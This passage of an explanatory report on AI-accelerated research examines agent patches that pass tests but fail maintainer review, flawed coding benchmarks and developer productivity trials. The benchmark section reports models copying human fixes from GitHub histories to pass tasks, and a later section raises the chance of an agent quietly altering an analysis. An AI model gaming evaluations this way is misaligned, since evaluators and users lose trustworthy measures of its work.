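A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. If AI greatly increases A₂ but doesn't change A₁, A can't rise above A₁, much as the project above can't speed up by more than 25%. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then stall, unless AI improved the first algorithm too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify.

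From the rough data available, they estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive between the two models, as they reported in a survey, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. A 15% rise per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

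Debugging alone could not close that gap. Even the full 25% available in the hypothetical project would cover fewer than two points on the index, and that gain could happen only once.

The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

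People who expect a large acceleration can accept Amdahl's law and still argue that its limits are temporary. If a project has five equally long stages, fully automating one makes the project 1.25 times as fast. Automating two makes it 1.67 times as fast, automating three makes it 2.5 times as fast, and automating four makes it 5 times as fast. The fourth stage alone doubles the speed. A small gain from automating debugging today is therefore poor evidence that automating more stages would add little.

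Anthropic similarly argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people could spend most of their time on that small fraction of the work while Claude did the rest. If choosing directions used to take 5% of the time, research could become at most 20 times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further, arguing that once AI automates AI research, feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

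The argument is sound as arithmetic, but it depends on the remaining stages getting faster too. Anthropic itself expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Having another AI do the review would remove that limit, but any wrong diagnoses it missed would get through. The limit on computing power is probably harder to overcome, because better ideas still need experiments, and it is unclear how often small experiments can replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

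## What reviewers find in code that passes its tests

How long a researcher must spend checking an agent's work depends on how often work that looks right still needs repair. Software projects provide the best evidence, because they run automatic tests on proposed changes and also have maintainers who decide whether to accept them. With models from 2024 and 2025, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after correcting for how often they reject human work. The tests also have faults, some of which make models look worse than they are.

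### Eighteen issues scored twice

In August 2025, METR compared automatic and human scoring on 18 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python library with 100,000. During METR's trial of experienced developers, maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

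The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in a basic harness. It received the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the human author's tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs (95% interval 19% to 57%).

METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The project could not have merged any of them without substantial further work.

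| Defect | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the maintainers took for the whole job. The estimates are rough because they come from METR's comparison with the human version, not from the people who wrote the original code.

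To resolve one issue, an agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. Its function passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the human-written one, but it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and didn't use an existing library function that did part of the job. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes. In another case, the agent's function returned a value where the human-written one returned nothing, and neither the issue nor the tests specified which was right.

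The study shows that a gap exists, but it has too few cases to estimate the gap's size precisely. Even if 18% of this agent's pull requests were fit to merge, METR would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 15. Only four passed the tests, so even if 53% of the agent's test-passing pull requests were fit to merge, the chance of finding none would also have been about 5%.

Both projects also have unusually strict standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. A researcher who repairs a loss mask for one experiment doesn't need a documentation page, so she could ignore much of what METR's reviewers objected to. But the main function was wrong in one of the four pull requests that passed their tests, and she couldn't ignore that.

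### Maintainers review patches that pass SWE-bench

METR's next comparison used SWE-bench, a popular benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model reads an issue and writes a patch (a change to the code). An automatic grader then runs tests taken from the original human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers checked for fairness.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. Most of the patches had passed the grader. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to judge each patch as they normally would, but to ignore missing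 tests.

Maintainers sometimes disagree about good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

This correction is exact if maintainers turn down 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they accept 10% of bad patches. If g is the true share of good patches, then

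0.34 = 0.68 × g + 0.10 × (1 − g)

and g is 41%, so the adjusted score of 50% would flatter the model. There is a possible error in the other direction too. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some and accepted them for that reason, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

The merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score after the correction, and 35 points below without it. Across the three projects, the corrected gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It barely changed when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the maintainers weren't just objecting to minor problems.

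In this study METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one maintainers would reject. If the tests often fail good patches, the true gap is smaller. METR checked this on a small sample of failed patches and found a valid patch for only one issue in 27. The result for patches that passed doesn't depend on this assumption.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, breaking other code or not solving the problem, and the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

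A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, in which a database search returned duplicates. A developer added one standard command to fix it, the tests passed, and the project accepted the patch. Developers later removed the patch because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used the same command and passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

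Yu and colleagues searched past code reviews for rules that a good patch should follow, such as where the program should handle an error, and linked 1,787 of them to 495 issues. Fewer than half of the patches that passed the tests followed all the rules that applied to them, and passing the tests had almost no statistical association with following the rules. An AI model judged whether each patch complied, so some verdicts are probably wrong.

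### Whether newer models do better

METR has only weak evidence that the automatic score is rising faster than the merge rate. The estimated difference is 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference is 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the automatic score.

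The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to the merge rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. A handful of models is far too little evidence for that conclusion. The merge rate can also stay flat while models progress from writing patches that don't work to writing patches that work but are untidy, which is roughly what METR saw between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

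METR also converted its results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automatic grader's scores, but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these figures are unstable because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths, and it draws no conclusion about the trend. METR's usual horizons also rely mainly on automatic scoring, so they might be shorter too if people judged whether the work was usable.

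The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. A more recent test, FrontierCode from the AI company Cognition, grades patches on criteria written by maintainers. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the hardest subset, 13.4%. Because those problems were selected for difficulty, the score can't be compared with METR's merge rates on ordinary issues or show whether models have improved since 2025.

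### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models' limitations or flaws in the problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a perfect programmer.

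In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. One such problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three bugs.

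The 59.4% applies only to problems o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of problems were flawed, so the audit suggests a substantially higher share. If models could solve none of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the 80.9% the best model had already reached.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which made OpenAI suspicious. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that this setting was added around Django 4.1, so it had evidently learned about it in training.

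To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. All three companies' models had therefore been trained on some of the material. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out, so these examples don't measure how often memory helps in a normal test.

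### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the tasks may take a professional hours to days and that people checked that they are solvable.

A day later, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported serious problems in a random sample of 100 tasks. Its author, who used Claude for the analysis, found that the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required change. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task had a test that wrongly required the condition "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so only an incorrect solution could pass.

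OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and engineers reviewing separately judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these faults must have raised scores. The best model had passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. It could have passed them because the tests were too lenient, because it remembered or guessed details that the tests required, or because it copied the answer.

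Models often copied existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories. In its study of 18 issues, METR excluded several runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

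*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how much copying raises scores. One frontier model copied the original solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 16% of the whole test, so copying may have added as much as 16 percentage points to the model's score.

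Dan and colleagues also repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. The table groups the faults they counted by how each affects scores.

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test machine decides the result | Lowers | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | Lowers | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 15 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Raises | 34 |
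| Instructions give away the solution | Raises | 22 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

These counts exaggerate how many tasks were badly broken. Most of the 247, for example, needed changes only to the files that run the tests and read the results. Still, faults that make correct work fail were much more common than faults that let bad work through. Datacurve, the maker of a competing test, has a similar complaint. It says in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* that SWE-bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

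On the 642 tasks that remained after the repairs, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 87.2%. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access so that no model could download a fix, but a model could still reproduce one from its training data because the tasks are public. They found some of the faults by examining failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which probably favours those two models slightly.

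Most of the best models' remaining failures seem to have been caused by flaws in the test. This makes it more likely that some of the research bugs Astra failed to fix were unsolvable too. But a score of 99.4% means only that the patches passed automatic tests, and nobody has published a maintainer review of them.

### Whether instructions and revision would help

METR doesn't claim that its results show a limit on what the models can do. Human developers usually revise a patch several times after review, whereas the agents submitted one version and got no comments. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems, which is reasonable because it is easy to tell an agent that it forgot the documentation.

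Yu and colleagues told agents which design rules applied to each issue before the agents started. Violations fell by at most 6.35 percentage points, and the violation rate stayed above 30%. So agents can know a rule and still break it, at least according to the AI judge. METR's 2025 study found a similar pattern. METR instructed the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, yet 11 of the 15 pull requests had formatting or typing errors.

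Many projects now include a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. The evidence that these files help is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports no measurable gain in correctness from real files in three Python projects, though the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 points. Correctness is also a poor measure here, because many of the reviewers' objections were to code that worked.

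*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that agents follow explicit instructions well but gain nothing from a general overview of the code. It also cites a study in which agents followed instructions less reliably as a session went on, much as they did in the shadow evaluations. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) recommends limiting these files to instructions that the project's general introduction lacks, such as specific conventions. A short list of these could plausibly fix many formatting and documentation defects.

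There is less evidence on revision. In live projects, where agents' pull requests can go through several rounds of comments, the merge rate is much higher than METR's results suggest. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, and maintainers merged 71.5% of them. The rate ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. But the comparison with METR has a strong selection effect, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

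Revision also takes the reviewer's time. If she accepts half of all first versions and half of all revised ones, allowing up to two revisions lets her accept 87.5% of the changes, but she does an average of 1.75 reviews per change instead of one, which increases the checking time in the earlier formula. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, which would answer the question better than any merge rate.

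Even a merged change may not do what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make slow code faster. Eighteen made the code faster, while nine made no significant difference or made it slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had fixed anything. A researcher can easily guard against this by first checking that the agent's test fails on the broken code.

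Instructions and revision would therefore probably fix most of the missing documentation, formatting errors and missing tests, which a reviewer can point out in a sentence. They would help less with a patch like the one for Django, because a reviewer must notice a fault before asking for a correction, and the developers who first accepted that patch missed its fault.

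## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI

Randomised trials measure AI's overall effect on developers' time, which may be negative if repairing an agent's patch takes longer than the time the agent saved. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. A second METR trial suggests that AI now saves time, but METR couldn't tell how much because too many developers avoided working without it. In a small trial published in 2026, people reproduced research results in about half the time with an agent. No published trial appears to measure research debugging.

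### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had on average worked on theirs for five years and made 1,500 changes. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. It offered no bonus for finishing more tasks, because that could have tempted them to lower their standards or split their work into smaller tasks.

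Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, broken into tasks of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flips, they couldn't pick easy ones for one condition, and extra code written with AI couldn't count as extra tasks.

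On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and they used its agent mode on 55% of these tasks. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They reported how long they worked on each task, including any corrections after a colleague's review.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder: developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. A plain comparison of average times, which shows 34% more time with AI, therefore exaggerates the effect. Becker and colleagues correct for difficulty with a regression:

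log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 if not, α and δ are estimated constants, and ε is the remaining variation. For tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. The estimate was 1.19, or 19% more time with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more.

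The interval only just excludes zero. Another method Becker and colleagues tried, which allows for the small number of developers, gives a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the large time savings people expected, but weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers down.

### Felt and measured speed

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated the cut at 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

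Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. She never does the same task both ways, so she can't easily discover her mistake.

The developers were better at comparing tasks with one another. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third). They apparently had a rough idea of which tasks suited AI but were too optimistic about how much it would help.

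This optimism may explain why the developers kept using AI when they were free to work without it. Some also found the work easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer may reasonably accept slower work that takes less effort, so liking the tool is poor evidence that it makes her more productive. Surveys of staff at AI laboratories depend on the same kind of judgement.

### Where the time went

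METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing at intervals of about ten seconds. They excluded faulty recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle slightly more.

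In the 100-minute example, reviewing and waiting would take about 15 of the 119 minutes. Prompting and idle time would add to that, and the developers saved too little time on coding and searching to make up for it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the optimism described above and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the changes away and did the job himself. This fits the earlier calculation that giving short tasks to an agent wastes time if the agent often fails.

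The developers' familiarity with their projects also seems to have mattered. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they considered themselves experts, while a developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours. The other two explanations were the size and complexity of the projects, and unwritten knowledge about them. For example, one developer knew that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving old data, but the model had no access to that information.

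Becker and colleagues judged six explanations unlikely. Their main checks were as follows.

| Possible explanation | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Developers had to use an unfamiliar editor | Those with similar editors in both conditions took 24% longer with AI |
| Developers broke the rules | They used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that banned it |
| Developers abandoned tasks selectively | Those who finished all their assigned tasks took 21% longer with AI |
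| Reported times were wrong | Recordings gave a 25% slowdown, and reports on the same tasks gave 24% |
| Some tasks had no review time yet | Extreme assumptions about it gave slowdowns of 14% and 23% |

For the remaining ten, the evidence was mixed or absent. The slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, which weakens the common objection that the developers lacked practice because only 44% had used Cursor before. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience seemed about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. Adding his tasks moved the estimated speedup for this group to about zero.

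These comparisons split 246 tasks into small groups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison. The five explanations are plausible, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### One maintainer's account

Domenic, the only active maintainer of jsdom, took part in the trial and wrote about it. His project is a million lines of JavaScript that reproduce much of a web browser. He completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, in about 31 hours over several weekends.

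The agent wrote tests that didn't follow the project's style, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. With a carefully refined prompt, it sometimes produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it went wrong and the developer had to restart the session. It also got stuck in loops over formatting errors and was slow to find files.

The models were surprisingly bad at turning web standards into code. Domenic thinks they relied on old versions of the standards from their training data instead of following the current text. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that isn't in the standard, with a made-up value. In research debugging, relying on outdated training data could hide the cause of a bug. In the invented example of the missing end marker, the software had changed in May, so a model that relied on how the library used to work would look in the wrong place.

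One of his AI tasks took 4 hours and 7 minutes, though he had forecast 30 minutes. The task was apparently to find out why a single test sometimes ran for more than 70 seconds, which is the closest thing to research debugging on his list. He wondered whether it would have taken even longer without AI. One task isn't enough to tell, and he also badly misjudged some tasks he did without AI, including a bug fix that took 6 minutes when he had forecast 20.

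AI made repetitive work more fun for one developer in the trial, because he treated it as a game in which the agent should do everything, but he doesn't think this made him faster. The screen recorder kept him focused both with and without AI. People who drift away from dull tasks when nobody is watching might therefore benefit from AI in a way the trial didn't measure.

Domenic doubted that more practice would have helped much, since agent mode is easy to learn. He expected larger gains from writing detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, giving each to its own agent, and reviewing the results as they came in.

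### METR's second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with reasons to doubt them. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories and were paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original trial.

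| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR didn't claim its figure for returning developers proves an 18% productivity boost, though some people have presented it that way. Both intervals in the second trial include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

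The shift from 19% more time to 18% less is probably not just chance. If the two estimates are independent and have 95% intervals, a change that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't, and they chose their tasks when working without AI had become much less attractive.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

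To see how this affects the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts each of the other four to half an hour.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
| Seven, with three of the good AI tasks held back | 14 | 12.5 | 11% |
| Six, with all four held back | 12 | 12 | 0% |

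The coin flip is fair in every case, so adding more developers who behave like this would not correct the estimate. A regression like METR's, which averages ratios instead of adding up hours, would give savings of 43%, 18% and zero, so it is biased in the same direction.

How large was the bias in the real trial? If w is the share of a developer's work that she holds back, measured in hours without AI, then

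true saving = (1 − w) × M + w × H

where M is the saving on the tasks she submits and H is the saving on those she holds back. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated a saving of about 6% overall. On tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, it was 12%.

If developers kept 20% of their work out of the trial and AI saved 12% of the time on that work, the true saving would be about 7%, and the bias would be small. If those tasks were instead like the one that AI could cut from 20 hours to two, the true saving would be about 23%. METR hasn't reported how much work developers kept out, and nobody timed those tasks. The true saving could be higher still among people who refused to take part.

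TFD also estimated a 25% saving for the developer who seemed to gain most from AI. That figure is probably too high, because the highest of 57 noisy estimates is usually due partly to luck.

Other problems distort the recorded times, including the parallel work described earlier. A developer who supervises two agents for an hour, each on a different task, might record an hour for each and so double the recorded time for work with AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the hard ones, the finished tasks without AI would be easier than those with AI, which would make AI look worse.

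Differences in quality could bias the result either way. Some developers said they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests when they had AI. Extra tests improve the work but take time, and untidy code saves time at first but may need repair later.

### METR's redesign

METR has listed several replacements for this design, each with a weakness. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay more, which should persuade more developers to accept a ban on AI. It could set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back, but they would then often work on unfamiliar problems, and familiarity seemed to matter in the first trial. It could also randomly assign each developer to work with or without AI on all their tasks, which would give them less reason to choose tasks selectively. But developers who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take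 part, and METR would need more participants to measure the effect as precisely.

METR also plans to use activity records and questionnaires. In a survey published in May 2026, it asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. They recalled that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, reported a multiple of 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. In March 2025, however, developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI while believing that they were faster. Both results could be right, because the survey covered other people and asked about value rather than time, but the trial is a good reason to doubt the size of the survey's figures.

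METR also has doubts about the estimates. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. A first look at public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. METR does not appear to have published results from a redesigned trial yet.

### Trials that found gains

Earlier trials mostly found that AI made developers more productive. In the best-known, from 2023, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 55.8% more productive.

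The task suited AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues note that the developers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. The developers wrote the program from scratch, so they had no existing code to understand or break. The tests also did most of the checking, work that took METR's developers a good deal of time.

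A larger study by Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments in which a total of 4,867 developers did their normal work. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If they worked the same number of hours, they spent about 21% less time per task. The gains were larger for less experienced developers, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) adds that they were also larger for those newer to their employer.

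The effect also varied between employers. *Engineering Signals* cites results showing that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

### People reproducing research papers

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to research debugging. Five people each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten published papers by getting the original code to run. They worked on five papers with an agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and on the other five without any generative AI. The 50 attempts covered 20 machine-learning and social science papers, and each attempt was limited to three hours.

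Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of very roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of those with it did.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, a person started it and it did all the work from there. The person could have done something else for much of that time, so the trial may understate the human hours saved. But the trial didn't measure how long it would take to check the result carefully.

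Some of this work was debugging, and participants reported that the agent had usefully fixed errors in the original code in 14 of the 25 sessions. The agent fully or partly overcame all but two of the 114 obstacles that Nadgir and colleagues found in the records, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unsolved. In separate benchmark runs, agents got the right answer 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and repaired it, and 68% of the time when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it.

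Problems are easier to notice when getting a paper's code to run than in research debugging. Most of the obstacles were missing software, broken files or crashes. People also knew the published result, whereas a researcher with a new experiment often doesn't know the right answer.

The trial had only five participants, all of them co-authors of the paper. It had no independent way to check whether a reproduction was correct, so an agent that quietly changed the analysis to reach the published number could have looked successful.

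### Why the results differ

| Trial | Work | AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A small new program | Copilot, by 2023 | 55.8% more productive |
| Cui and colleagues | Normal work at companies | Early coding assistants | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Projects the developers knew well | Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Other people's research code | GPT-5.4 in Codex | About half the time |

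The older trials by Peng and Cui found gains with weaker AI than METR's first trial used, so better tools can't explain why METR found a slowdown. They could explain much of the change between METR's two trials and some of the large effect that Nadgir and colleagues found.

Familiarity with the code probably explains more of the difference. METR's first group knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from a model. Nadgir's participants had never seen the code before, so an agent could save them from having to read it, find the main program and install its dependencies. Cui's less experienced developers gained more than the experienced ones, which fits this explanation.

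METR's second trial fits the familiarity explanation less neatly. The new developers' projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more, but these developers saved only 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the returning developers. The difference could easily be chance, or the two groups may have held back different tasks from the trial. Familiarity is still a likely explanation, but establishing it would take a trial that deliberately varies how well developers know the code.

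Task length may also matter. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, which left little time to save after briefing the AI and reviewing its output. But Peng's developers also had a small task and still worked much faster with AI, so the time needed for checking may matter more than task length.

Much of the disagreement also comes from what the trials measured. Cui counted completed tasks, which can increase when a developer splits one change into two pull requests. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code for every hour they had forecast on tasks that allowed AI. Since those tasks also took 19% longer, this was about 24% more code per hour worked. The 47% difference could be due to chance, but counting lines of code would have shown a gain in the same trial where METR measured a slowdown.

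METR's measure has the opposite weakness. It misses useful work that developers take on only when they have AI. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. They conclude that AI can help but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

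The time taken on one task also doesn't measure what the developer learns from it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who worked with and without a coding agent. Those with an agent were more productive and produced better code at first, but they understood the code less well and found it harder to use afterwards. When they had to extend it, they were only about as accurate as those who had worked without an agent.

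### Applying the trials to research debugging

A researcher who debugs her own experiment resembles METR's maintainers, because she knows the code and remembers why she wrote it. If the fault is in a shared library or a colleague's data pipeline, she is closer to Nadgir's participants. The trials therefore suggest that AI would help her more with bugs in shared or colleagues' code, but neither tested silent bugs that take days to find.

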